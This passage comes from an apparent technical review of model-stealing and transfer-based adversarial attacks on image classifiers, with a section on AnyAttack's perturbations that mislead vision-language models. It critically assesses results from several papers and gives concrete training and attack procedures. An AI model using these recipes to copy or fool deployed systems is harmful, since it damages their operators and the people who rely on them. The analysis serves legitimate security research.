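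Later methods that use no real images need fewer queries, though an attacker who can download photographs does not need to generate images. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) gets additional training signal from augmented images without extra queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) claims to present the first such attack that works with fewer queries than there are images in the target's training set, and reports using two orders of magnitude fewer queries than comparable attacks.

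### Copying a classifier with MixMatch

Suppose the attacker has 50,000 photographs but can query the target on only 250 of them. Ordinary training uses only those 250. Semi-supervised learning also uses the other 49,750, on the assumption that similar pictures usually belong to the same class. It uses the unlabelled images to locate clusters and the target's answers to label them. If photographs of ships form a cluster, one labelled ship can be enough to label the whole cluster.

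Jagielski and colleagues tested this with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method in which the model guesses labels for the unlabelled images and trains on them along with the real labels. Their target classifiers were 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 97.36% accurate on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house-number digits. The table gives the fidelity of the copies on test images.

| Dataset | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
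|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

On both datasets, MixMatch produced a better copy with 250 queries than ordinary training did with 4,000, 16 times as many. Its advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 35 percentage points at 250 queries to 7 at 4,000, because the labelled images already contain more of the information that the unlabelled ones could add.

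The two rows for each dataset differ only in whether the copy also learned from unlabelled images, so comparing them isolates the effect of those images. But the conditions were very favourable to the attacker, because the unlabelled images were the target's own training images and the target returned probabilities for every class. A real attacker would rarely have either. The table also measures agreement only on ordinary images, so it gives no direct evidence about adversarial ones.

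On ImageNet, Jagielski and colleagues used a different method, which also trains the substitute to predict how each image has been rotated. The attacker trains it on four copies of each image, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. One output layer predicts the class and another predicts the rotation. The rotation task needs no class labels because the attacker already knows how each copy was rotated. To predict rotations correctly, the network has to learn what objects look like and which way up they belong. The class layer uses the same internal features, so its predictions improve too.

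The target was a very large classifier that was trained on a billion Instagram images and had 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The attacker queried it on about 130,000 of ImageNet's training images, a tenth of the total, and used the rest without labels. Fidelity here is a looser measure based on the top five classes.

| Substitute | 10% queried | 10% queried, with rotation task | 100% queried |
|---|---|---|---|
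| ResNet-v2-50 | 84.2% | 84.7% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 86.4% | 88.2% | 96.2% |

The rotation task recovered 1.8 of the 9.8 points that the larger network lost when only a tenth of the images were queried, and 0.5 of the 10.4 points that the smaller one lost. These gains are small compared with MixMatch's on CIFAR-10, and they took 520 times as many queries. The method accounts for part of the difference, and Jagielski and colleagues expected better results as semi-supervised learning on ImageNet improved. The number of classes also matters. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, 250 queries provide 25 labels per class, while providing as many per class on ImageNet would take 25,000 queries.

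### How SemiAdv trains its substitute

*SemiAdv* uses this kind of training to make adversarial images against a target that returns only its top label. Its training stage closely follows MixMatch.

1. Choose a random subset of the auxiliary images and query each of them once. The rest stay unlabelled.
2. Take a batch from each group and alter the images at random, for example by resizing or cropping them. Make one altered copy of each labelled image and N copies of each unlabelled one.
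3. Run the N copies of an unlabelled image through the substitute and average the N sets of class probabilities. The average is the substitute's guess for that image.
4. Sharpen the guess, which means raising its largest probabilities at the expense of the others.
5. Blend each image in the batch with another one picked at random, and blend their labels in the same proportion (mixup).
6. Update the substitute's weights to reduce its error on both groups, then return to step 2 with a new batch.

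Averaging the substitute's predictions over altered copies of an image makes the guessed label more stable. Cropping a photograph of a cat should not change its label, so if the substitute predicts "cat" for some crops and "dog" for others, the average will show this uncertainty. Training then moves the predictions for all the copies towards the same guess.

The sharpening formula is

pₖ = p̄ₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ p̄ⱼ^(1/T)

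with p̄ for the averaged guess and T for the temperature, which Fan and colleagues set to 0.5. At that value each probability is squared, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one again. Take an average guess of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, with a total of 0.46, so the sharpened guess is about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Its entropy is 0.59, compared with 0.90 before. Active learning would spend a query on an image this uncertain. Sharpening instead pushes the substitute to make up its mind, which costs nothing but reinforces the error if the leading guess is wrong.

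Mixup takes a fraction ζ of one image and 1 − ζ of the other:

x′ = ζx + (1 − ζ)x̂

p′ = ζp + (1 − ζ)p̂

The fraction ζ is random but never below 0.5, so the first image always contributes at least half. If ζ is 0.8, blending a cat image labelled (1, 0, 0) with the image whose sharpened guess is given above produces a cat with the other image faintly visible, labelled (0.96, 0.04, 0.00). Training on such blends discourages the substitute from changing its answer abruptly between one image and another.

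For labelled images, SemiAdv uses cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. For unlabelled images, it uses the squared difference between the guess and the substitute's current output. This loss never exceeds 2, so one badly wrong guess can have only a limited effect on training.

The printed algorithm adds the two losses together, but the list of settings includes a weight of 75 that the formula omits. Judging by its symbol, the weight applies to the unlabelled loss. Leaving mixup aside, suppose the substitute outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for an unlabelled image and trains towards the sharpened guess. The squared difference is 0.05, while a labelled cat with the same output has a cross-entropy of 0.51. The unlabelled image therefore contributes about a tenth as much to the total loss as the labelled one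 without the weight, and about seven times as much with it. The experiments most likely used the weight, in which case anyone who follows the printed algorithm will train a different substitute.

After training, the attacker runs IPGD, Fan and colleagues' modified version of PGD, on the substitute. IPGD takes the usual signed steps, but when the perturbation exceeds ε, it returns to the previous image and tries again with a smaller step, up to a set number of times. As printed, the algorithm measures this perturbation from the noisy starting image instead of the original. The smaller steps are meant to explore directions that the larger steps skipped, and so produce perturbations that transfer better.

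### Success by number of queries

Fan and colleagues randomly split each dataset's training images in half. They trained the target on one half and gave the attacker the other as auxiliary images. For CIFAR-10, each half had 25,000 images, and the attacker queried the target with between 100 and 1,600 of its own. This test is stricter than the one by Jagielski and colleagues, since the attacker has none of the target's training images and sees no probabilities. But both halves come from the same collection and have the same classes in nearly the same proportions, which is a closer match than most real attackers could get.

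There were three target architectures (MobileNet, GoogLeNet and PreActResNet-18) and two substitutes (EfficientNet and Wide ResNet-28). All five are convolutional networks. The untargeted success rates, averaged over the six pairs, were:

| Queries | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.4% | 74.2% | 47.5% |
| 200 | 82.3% | 76.1% | 62.1% |
| 400 | 84.6% | 78.5% | 73.8% |
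| 800 | 85.9% | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| 1,600 | 91.3% | 84.9% | 84.3% |

Even the largest budget, which the attacker spends only once, would fit inside the free allowance of 2,500 queries that Ilyas and colleagues quoted.

The first few hundred queries matter most on CIFAR-10, where going from 100 to 400 adds 26 points and going from 400 to 1,600 adds another 11. On the two easier datasets, the attacker already gets most of the benefit from 100 queries, which is only about ten labels per class.

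With 1,600 queries, targeted attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time on MNIST, 58.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 54.7% on CIFAR-10, between 26 and 30 points below the untargeted rates. Fan and colleagues give no targeted results for fewer queries.

The choice of substitute mattered most when queries were scarce. These are the CIFAR-10 results for each substitute, with the range over the three targets in brackets:

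| Queries | EfficientNet | Wide ResNet-28 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.3% (48.9–61.3) | 38.7% (35.1–42.6) |
| 200 | 60.8% (53.4–65.0) | 63.3% (61.6–64.9) |
| 400 | 73.3% (69.7–75.8) | 74.2% (72.7–75.6) |
| 800 | 77.8% (73.7–81.3) | 79.9% (77.2–83.4) |
| 1,600 | 83.0% (82.4–83.7) | 85.5% (83.7–87.5) |

At 100 queries, the attack scores 18 points lower with the worse of the two substitutes. From 200 queries onwards, the two substitutes are within about 3 points of each other. On MNIST, EfficientNet had the higher average at every budget. Fan and colleagues conclude that the attack reaches almost 80% whatever the architectures. On CIFAR-10, that conclusion is fair from about 800 queries, but wrong for the small budgets that make the method attractive.

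Small differences in these tables probably mean little. On MNIST, the EfficientNet substitute fooled MobileNet on 88.9% of images after 400 queries and on 85.4% after 800. More labels should not make an attack worse, so chance in training or in the selection of images can evidently move a result by 3 points or more. IPGD's gain over ordinary PGD is about that size. It was 1.6 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST at 800 queries IPGD did slightly worse (85.9% against 86.6%). The number of steps matters far more than the decay rule. FGSM, which takes only one step, reached 55.6% on CIFAR-10 with 1,600 queries, compared with 81.8% for PGD.

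### Gaps in the evidence for SemiAdv

SemiAdv's results do not support its abstract's claim of a success rate above 90% from a few hundred queries on average. The average passes 90% only on MNIST, the easiest of the three datasets, and only at 1,600 queries. The best of the eighteen combinations of dataset, target and substitute reached 88.9% at 400 queries, and one reached 91.0% at 800.

A more important gap is that Fan and colleagues never train the same substitute on the queried images alone. They compare SemiAdv only with attacks that differ from it in several ways at once, so their results cannot show how much of its success comes from the unlabelled images. The best evidence is still the comparison by Jagielski and colleagues, which measures agreement rather than transfer. A gain of 35 points in agreement very likely improves transfer, but neither paper shows by how much.

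The perturbation limit is also unclear. Fan and colleagues say they use the same constraint as DaST, but DaST reports average perturbation sizes rather than a limit. We can estimate the limit, ε, from DaST's FGSM results, because FGSM changes every value by exactly ε unless the value reaches the end of the pixel range. The average sizes were 1.54 on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on MNIST. If these are L2 norms, as the notation suggests, ε was at least 7 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and at least 49 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 value is close to the usual limit of 8, but the MNIST value is a strong perturbation, which makes the high success rates on MNIST less impressive.

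The success rates may also be slightly inflated. Fan and colleagues define the success rate as the target's error rate on adversarial images, measured over the whole test set. If they did not first remove images the target already misclassified, those count as successes. That would hardly change the MNIST figures, but a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on half the usual data could well make enough mistakes to affect the results.

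All three datasets have ten classes and images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. The paper gives settings for training on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but reports no results for it. The weak effect of unlabelled images on ImageNet in the earlier experiments suggests that the method most needs testing on targets with many classes.

*Spanning Attack* had launched a black-box attack with only unlabelled images in 2020, by a different method, although Fan and colleagues claim that no earlier method could. Copycat CNN (2018) had copied classifiers by sending them random unlabelled images, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) includes it among the standard copying attacks. Fan and colleagues also make the narrower claim that they are the first to use semi-supervised learning for such an attack. Jagielski and colleagues had already copied classifiers with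 MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, and named adversarial examples as one reason for wanting a faithful copy, but they did not use their MixMatch copies to attack the target. SemiAdv adds this step, with hard labels and images the target had not trained on.

### What has replaced MixMatch

Newer work considers attackers whose images come from a different source than the target's. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, point out that Jagielski and colleagues' results left this case open. Their main target detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images and returns only its top label. The attacker has 15,800 frames from a separate public set of ultrasound videos and queries the target with 5,000 of them.

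They first tried FixMatch, a popular and simpler successor to MixMatch. FixMatch guesses a label from a lightly altered copy of an image, keeps the guess only if the model is confident, and trains the model to give the same answer on a heavily altered copy. It made the substitute slightly worse. Their own method, QueryWise, replaces the substitute's guesses about itself with guesses from two other models:

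- The anchor is an ordinary substitute trained only on the queried images. It stays fixed, so it cannot drift away from what the target actually answered.
- The teacher starts as a copy of the anchor and then follows the new substitute slowly. After each batch, its weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the new substitute's. It can therefore learn from the unlabelled images without reacting to every batch.

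The new substitute trains on the target's labels and learns to match the full probabilities of both models on unlabelled images. It skips images where the anchor's highest probability is below 0.95. Probabilities carry more information than single labels, which matters here because the target's top label for an unfamiliar image may not be very informative.

Raj and colleagues combined QueryWise with two ways of choosing what to query. One is random choice. The other, k-Center, is an active-learning rule that spreads the queries over images unlike one another. With a ResNet-50 substitute, the results were:

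| Images queried | Training | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Queried images only | 71.3% |
| Random | FixMatch | 66.4% |
| Random | QueryWise | 74.6% |
| k-Center | Queried images only | 68.9% |
| k-Center | QueryWise | 80.3% |

All of these percentages are multiples of 1/122, so the test set probably had 122 images. In that case FixMatch lost six images and QueryWise with random queries gained four, which could easily be chance. The gain of fourteen images with k-Center is more convincing. Jagielski and colleagues also expected active and semi-supervised learning to work well together, because active learning chooses which images to label and semi-supervised learning makes better use of those labels. SemiAdv still picks its queries at random, so adding active learning is an obvious way to improve it.

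The gains are much smaller than those of MixMatch on CIFAR-10, even with twenty times as many queries as MixMatch's smallest budget. This is probably partly because the images are different. Frames from 64 videos also repeat one another heavily, so 15,800 of them vary far less than 15,800 separate photographs. Raj and colleagues measure the copy's diagnostic accuracy and its agreement with the target, but they do not make adversarial images, so their results do not show whether QueryWise would produce better attacks than MixMatch.

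An attacker can also use images it never queries by starting from a pretrained network. The QueryWise substitute, for instance, starts from weights that someone else trained on ImageNet. Such a network already has general visual features, so the queries only have to teach it the target's classes. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds that copying attacks still recover meaningful behaviour when queries are restricted and the attacker's data differ substantially from the target's. This finding again concerns the copy rather than adversarial images made on it.

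According to *Attackers Can Do Better*, a substitute trained from scratch copies a target better if the target was also trained from scratch than if it started from pretrained weights. Tests on targets trained from scratch, like the CIFAR-10 classifiers above, may therefore overstate how well such a substitute would copy the many current classifiers that start from pretrained weights.

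## Attacking without any queries

Sometimes the attacker cannot query the target, for example because the classifier runs inside a closed product. The attacker then has to create the adversarial image using another model and rely on it transferring to the target. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker has neither the target's training data nor any model pretrained on a large dataset. For each picture to be altered, the attacker collects at most 20 images from two classes, including the picture itself, trains a small network on them and attacks that network.

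### Why an ordinary classifier fails on 20 images

A classifier with millions of weights can learn 20 labels by memorising any feature that separates the pictures, such as the colour of the background. Li and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet classifiers on 20 labels. The networks soon fitted their training images, but they classified only 68.5% and 63.7% of new images from the same two classes correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Standard remedies for memorising, such as randomly altering the training images, helped only a little. Adversarial images made using these classifiers reduced the average accuracy of real targets only from 87.6% to 81.3%.

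An autoencoder is less prone to this problem because it has to output a whole image. At 224 by 224 pixels, 20 pictures give it about three million values to reproduce, instead of 20 labels. It minimises

L = (1/n) · Σ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

where Enc is the encoder, Dec the decoder and n the number of images. A plain autoencoder learns edges and textures this way, but it can rebuild a cat and a dog equally well without learning what distinguishes them. Li and colleagues therefore changed the task.

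### Three training tasks

The first two tasks damage the image and train the network to restore it:

L = (1/n) · Σ ‖Dec(Enc(T(xᵢ))) − xᵢ‖²

In the rotation task, T rotates the image as Jagielski and colleagues did, but the network has to redraw it upright instead of predicting the angle. In the jigsaw task, T cuts the image into four tiles and shuffles them. Both tasks encourage the network to learn how the parts of an object fit together, and neither needs labels.

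The third task uses prototypes. The attacker picks one image at random from each class, x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾, and trains the network to output the prototype of whichever class the input belongs to:

L = (1/n) · Σ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽ʸ⁾‖², where y is the class of xᵢ

With ten huskies and ten teapots, the network must turn every husky into the same prototype husky and every teapot into the same prototype teapot, so it has to tell the two classes apart. The attacker can add more decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes. Li and colleagues classified 73.1% of new images correctly by using several decoders and assigning each image to the class with the closer prototypes.

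The prototype task produces the strongest attack, but it needs a class label for each of the 20 images. Only the rotation and jigsaw tasks use unlabelled images.

### Giving an autoencoder an adversarial loss

An autoencoder has no class scores for an attack to lower. Li and colleagues make a substitute for them out of distances between images:

p = exp(−λ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x⁺‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−λ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − xⱼ‖²)

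L = −log p

Here x⁺ is the image the network should output, which is the original picture in the first two tasks and the class prototype in the third. The sum runs over x⁺ and some images from the other class, and λ is 1. Suppose the output has a squared distance of 1 from x⁺ and 3 from a single image of the other class. Then p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If a perturbation changes the distances to 2.5 and 2, p falls to 0.38 and the loss rises to 0.97. The attacker can follow the gradient of this loss just as they would follow the gradient of a classifier's loss.

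Even when training uses no labels, the comparison images come from the other class, so the attacker has to know that they show something different. The attacker can easily choose them by hand, but then only the training stage is strictly free of labels.

The attack has two stages. The first runs 200 steps of PGD without the random start, with a step size of one grey level. The second takes 100 steps to push the encoder's features further in the direction the first stage moved them. The adversarial loss matters less than its role in the first stage suggests. When Li and colleagues skipped that stage and instead pushed the features towards those of an ordinary picture from the other class, the target models' average accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 31.3% for the full attack with prototypes.

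### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet validation images and tested them on eight convolutional networks. The table gives the networks' average accuracy on the attacked images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Substitute | Labels for training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | Yes | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Plain autoencoder | No | 57.8% | 65.1% |
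| Jigsaw | No | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Rotation | No | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Prototypes, 1 decoder | Yes | 33.9% | 45.7% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders | Yes | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50, full ImageNet training set | Yes | 36.3% | 39.2% |

On unaltered images, the targets' average accuracy was 87.6%, ranging from 83.9% for MobileNet v2 to 90.4% for PNASNet. At ε = 0.1, the plain autoencoder lowered the average by about 30 points, the rotation task by about 42, and the labelled prototypes by about 56. With the rotation task, accuracy fell to 26.0% for MobileNet v2 but only to 59.9% for PNASNet.

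At ε = 0.1, the prototype attack, with 20 images, beats the attack that uses a ResNet-50 substitute trained on 1.2 million. Reducing ε to 0.08 weakens the prototype attack by 12 points and the ResNet-50 attack by 3, which puts the ResNet-50 attack ahead. Li and colleagues give no results for the smaller limits that most other work uses. They describe the ResNet-50 attack as 300 steps of the first stage, apparently without the second stage that makes perturbations transfer better. If so, the comparison gives the autoencoders an advantage at both limits.

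Collecting more unlabelled images might not help. The prototype attack improved with more images, but the rotation and jigsaw attacks seemed to work better with fewer. Li and colleagues attribute this to their limit of 15,000 training steps, since a smaller set is easier to learn in that many steps.

### A drawn pattern at the same limit

At ε = 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, faint moiré-like patterns may be visible in the adversarial images, as Li and colleagues report. Such a large limit also makes the targets easy to fool by cruder means. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, use no auxiliary images, training or substitute model. They draw concentric circles with a plotting program, repeat them across the picture, and swap the fine detail of the photograph for the fine detail of the drawing:

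x_adv = clip( blur(x) + pattern − blur(pattern) )

The clipping keeps every value within ε of the original.

At 25.5 grey levels, the circles fooled ten ImageNet classifiers on 98.1% of images on average. The 20-decoder prototype attack averaged 68.7% on eight of those classifiers, according to Li and colleagues' table, while the circles averaged 97.8% on the same eight. The true gap is probably larger, because the 68.7% includes images that the targets misclassified before any attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues used only images that all the undefended ImageNet targets classified correctly.

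The circles contain no information about the target or the object in the photograph, so a high success rate at this limit is poor evidence that a substitute has learned what the target relies on. The substitute may only have found a texture that disturbs most convolutional networks. The circles also take much less computation than the autoencoder attack, which can need 15,000 training steps before it produces anything.

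### The Clarifai celebrity test

Li and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser. They trained each substitute on ten photographs of two people. At ε = 0.1, adversarial images made with these substitutes cut the service's accuracy from 100% to 15.4%. Images made with ArcFace, a face recognition network trained on millions of images, reduced it to 14.3%.

At ε = 0.08, accuracy was 33.7% with the small substitutes and 21.9% with ArcFace, so the gap widened from 1 point to 12. On ImageNet, too, the small substitutes lost more effectiveness under a tighter perturbation limit. The test shows that an attack with no queries can work on a commercial system when the perturbation is large. It is weaker evidence that unlabelled images are enough for such an attack, because the attack appears to have used prototypes, which require the attacker to know who is in each photograph.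 In tests on open face recognition models, rotation was the best of the unlabelled tasks, and the jigsaw networks failed to learn, partly because shuffling the tiles destroys the structure of a face.

### Attacking only the first layers

An attacker with somewhat more images can train one substitute and reuse it. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Its deep layers, which combine features into classes, are poor after so little training. The shallow layers mostly detect edges and textures, which a network can learn from few images, so the attack uses those layers. It alters the picture until its shallow features resemble those of a guide image that shows something else.

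Even the shallow layers differ somewhat from the target's. Suppose the substitute's first layer multiplies the image by weights W, and the target's corresponding weights are W + WA for some unknown matrix A. Then

(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax)

so the error in the weights has the same effect as changing the image by Ax. The attacker does not know A, but can look for a perturbation that still works under the worst small change:

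x_adv = argmin over x′ of max over Δ, Δ′ of d( φ(x_g + Δ), φ(x′ + Δ′) )

Here φ gives the shallow features, x_g is the guide image, d is a distance, and Δ and Δ′ have their own size limit. The inner step finds the Δ and Δ′ that most increase the distance between the two sets of features, and the outer step changes x′ to reduce that distance.

The results below are averages over seven ImageNet classifiers at ε = 0.1, with PGD as the basic attack.

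| Training images for the substitute | What the attack uses | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 67.0% |
| 1,000 labelled | Final output | 50.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | Shallow layers | 26.7% |
| 1,000 labelled | Shallow layers, with worst-case changes | 17.4% |
| 1,000 unlabelled | Shallow layers, with worst-case changes | 18.1% |
| Full training set, labelled | Final output | 14.3% |

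For the unlabelled version, Sun and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. The attack was less than one point weaker without labels, compared with the 14-point gap between rotation and prototypes in the autoencoder attack. This makes sense if the attack depends mainly on edges and textures, which are much the same across classes.

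Sun and colleagues compare their 17.4% with 29.3% for the prototype attack on the same seven architectures, but they copied the second figure from Li and colleagues, whose versions of those networks had a clean accuracy of 87.1% instead of 67.0%. A fairer measure is the share of correct answers that each attack removes, which is 66% for the prototypes, 50% for rotation and 73% for the unlabelled shallow-layer attack. The shallow-layer attack is substantially better than rotation, but it uses 1,000 images instead of 20, and the drawn circles still do better at this limit.

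### dSVA and self-supervised encoders

Attackers can now download large networks trained on unlabelled photographs, so they no longer have to train on a handful of images. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds an attack called dSVA on two of these networks, DINO and MAE, both vision transformers trained on ImageNet without its labels. DINO is trained to produce matching features for different views of the same image, which makes it sensitive to overall shape. MAE is trained to fill in hidden patches of an image, which makes it more sensitive to local texture.

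dSVA does not run PGD on each picture. It trains a generator, a network that takes a photograph and outputs an adversarial version in one pass:

1. Give the generator a photograph x and clip its output to within ε of x, which produces x_adv.
2. Run both images through DINO and MAE, which stay fixed, and take the features from the second-to-last layer.
3. Give more weight to the patches to which each encoder pays most attention, which tend to lie on the main object.
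4. Update the generator to make the features of x_adv less similar to those of x.

The loss is

L = ½ · cos( S₁ ⊙ F₁(x), S₁ ⊙ F₁(x_adv) ) + ½ · cos( S₂ ⊙ F₂(x), S₂ ⊙ F₂(x_adv) )

where F₁ and F₂ are the features from DINO and MAE, S₁ and S₂ are the attention weights, ⊙ means multiplying value by value, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way.

How well the attack works depends on which features it uses. Inside a transformer, each patch has a "query" and a "key", two lists of numbers, and the match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. (These queries are unrelated to queries to the target.) Wu and colleagues got the best results from DINO's keys and MAE's queries. The layer's ordinary output did worse, especially with MAE.

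Training used one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and took about seven hours on one high-end consumer graphics card. Wu and colleagues tested the generator on 1,000 other images at a limit of 10 grey levels, well below the autoencoder attack's 25.5. The table gives average fooling rates for six convolutional networks, five transformers and one MLP-Mixer, an architecture that uses neither convolution nor attention. The last row shows CDA, an older generator attack, trained against a transformer that had learned from ImageNet's labels.

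| Generator trained against | Convolutional | Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% | 78.8% |
| MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% | 56.6% |
| DINO and MAE (full dSVA) | 91.7% | 63.6% | 85.4% |
| Label-trained transformer (CDA) | 84.7% | 63.6% | 80.6% |

Using both encoders clearly helps, which supports the idea that they capture different things. dSVA beats CDA by 7 points on convolutional networks but has no advantage on transformers, where the full dSVA ranges from 41.3% on MaxViT to 85.2% on LeViT. This is a smaller advantage than Wu and colleagues suggest when they describe dSVA as consistently outperforming its rivals. When they replaced the self-supervised transformers with a label-trained one, their method did worse on every target. Self-supervised features therefore seem better for this method, but an attacker with a label-trained network and a different method can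 come close.

In these tests, the attacker also has images that a real one might not have. DINO, MAE and the generator were all trained on the same ImageNet photographs as most of the targets, but without the labels. Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on classifiers of other kinds of images. On nine classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft, dSVA's fooling rate was between 47% and 90%. It was 43% on CIFAR-100 and 22% on CIFAR-10, but only 12% on STL-10 (another set of everyday objects) and 9% on house numbers.

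The drawn circles can also be roughly compared with dSVA on the nine specialised classifiers, since Zhang and colleagues attacked the same three architectures on the same three datasets, also at 10 grey levels. The circles fooled 39% on average and dSVA 70%. The two papers report results 17 points apart for another attack they both tested, so their measurements do not match exactly, but the 31-point gap between the circles and dSVA is nearly twice as large. At smaller limits, a perturbation learned from images seems to have a real advantage over a fixed pattern.

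### AnyAttack and vision-language models

A generator can also learn to imitate a chosen picture. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a targeted attack on vision-language models, which match pictures with text or answer questions about them. For example, the goal might be to make the model respond to a photograph of a landscape as if it showed a dog.

AnyAttack starts from CLIP, a public network trained to match images with their captions. CLIP's image encoder E turns a picture x into a list of 512 numbers, and a decoder learns to turn that list into a perturbation δ. Training adds δ to an unrelated picture x_r and rewards the decoder when

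E(x_r + δ) ≈ E(x)

so that the encoder sees x_r as if it were x. Each picture serves as its own target, which is why this stage needs no labels. The loss is contrastive. For a batch of n pictures with encodings zᵢ, and with zᵢ′ as the encoding of the picture that carries the i-th perturbation,

L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log( exp(zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ′/τ) )

The loss is small when each disguised picture is closer to its own target than the other disguised pictures are. The temperature τ starts at 1 and falls to 0.07, so the other disguised pictures closest to that target count for more as training goes on. Training adds each perturbation to five different pictures so that it doesn't depend on one background.

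Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, without using the captions. At 1,800 images per step, they went through the collection more than twice. They then adapted the decoder to smaller datasets, and some versions used two auxiliary networks trained on ImageNet, presumably with its class labels. The limit was 16 grey levels. The table shows how often the target associated the disguised picture with the text for the chosen one. The retrieval tests search a collection for matching captions or pictures. Each score is the average of three shares: searches that find the match in the top one, top five and top ten results.

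| Test | Best earlier attack | AnyAttack, CLIP only | AnyAttack with auxiliary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.9% | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Retrieval, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.2% | 17.3% | 33.7% |
| Judging whether a description fits | 24.8% | 17.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | – | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | – | 38% |

Much of the improvement comes from the auxiliary networks. With CLIP alone, AnyAttack is only slightly ahead of the best earlier attack on retrieval from the larger CLIP model, and it is behind on judging descriptions. The web images also contribute, since a decoder trained from scratch on the smaller dataset did significantly worse. But the strongest version still relies on labels, because CLIP learned from captions and the auxiliary networks learned from ImageNet.

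The two commercial models, both since superseded, were each given 100 disguised pictures. The test was lenient, counting an attack as a success if the model rated the chosen picture's text "highly" or "partially" relevant. Two of the earlier attacks scored between 0% and 2%, so the models rarely gave those answers by accident. Still, the attack failed on more than 60% of the pictures, which does not fit the abstract's claim that it transfers "seamlessly" to commercial systems. For Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot, Zhang and colleagues show individual examples but no success rates.

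*VisInject* (2026), which reuses AnyAttack's published weights, points out a further limit on AnyAttack's targeting. The attacker can choose the picture to imitate but cannot use AnyAttack to encode a particular phrase for the model to output.

Zhang and colleagues did not test AnyAttack on ordinary image classifiers, so its results provide little evidence about them. Its success rates are also not comparable with dSVA's, because dSVA only has to cause a wrong label and works within a smaller perturbation limit. dSVA is better evidence that attackers can use downloaded self-supervised networks to fool classifiers without sending any queries.

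## When attacks on the substitute also fool the target

An adversarial image made on a substitute is useful only if it also fools the target, and fooling rates so far vary widely. dSVA's fooling rate was about 92% on convolutional ImageNet networks but 9% on a classifier of house numbers. Researchers attribute such differences mainly to how closely the two models' gradients align and how quickly the substitute's gradient changes between nearby images.

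### Aligned gradients

Let g_T be the gradient of the target's loss at some picture and g_S the gradient of the substitute's loss. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about g_T · δ. An attacker with an L2 limit of ε can compute only g_S, so they move a distance ε in that direction, and the target's loss changes by

rise ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length ‖g_T‖ depends only on the target and describes how sensitive it is to small changes. The cosine describes how well the substitute's gradient stands in for the target's.

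The substitute's gradient can be useful even when its cosine with the target's gradient is small. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the target's gradient. A substitute gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is 84 degrees away from the target's, but a step along it raises the target's loss about 39 times as much as a random step of the same length.

PGD under an L-infinity limit uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient, g_S, so those signs need to match the target's gradient, g_T, mainly where g_T is large. Suppose g_T is (3, −1, 2) and g_S is (1, 2, 1). The cosine between them is only 0.33, but a signed step adds ε to all three input values and raises the target's loss by 3ε − ε + 2ε = 4ε, out of a possible 6ε.

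Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, attribute transfer mainly to the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. They use three metrics: the length of the target's gradient, the cosine between the target's and the substitute's gradients, and how much the substitute's loss on a given image changes with different training data. A complex substitute can fit accidents of its training data, which then partly shape its gradient. Demontis and colleagues confirmed their analysis on a wide range of linear and non-linear classifiers.

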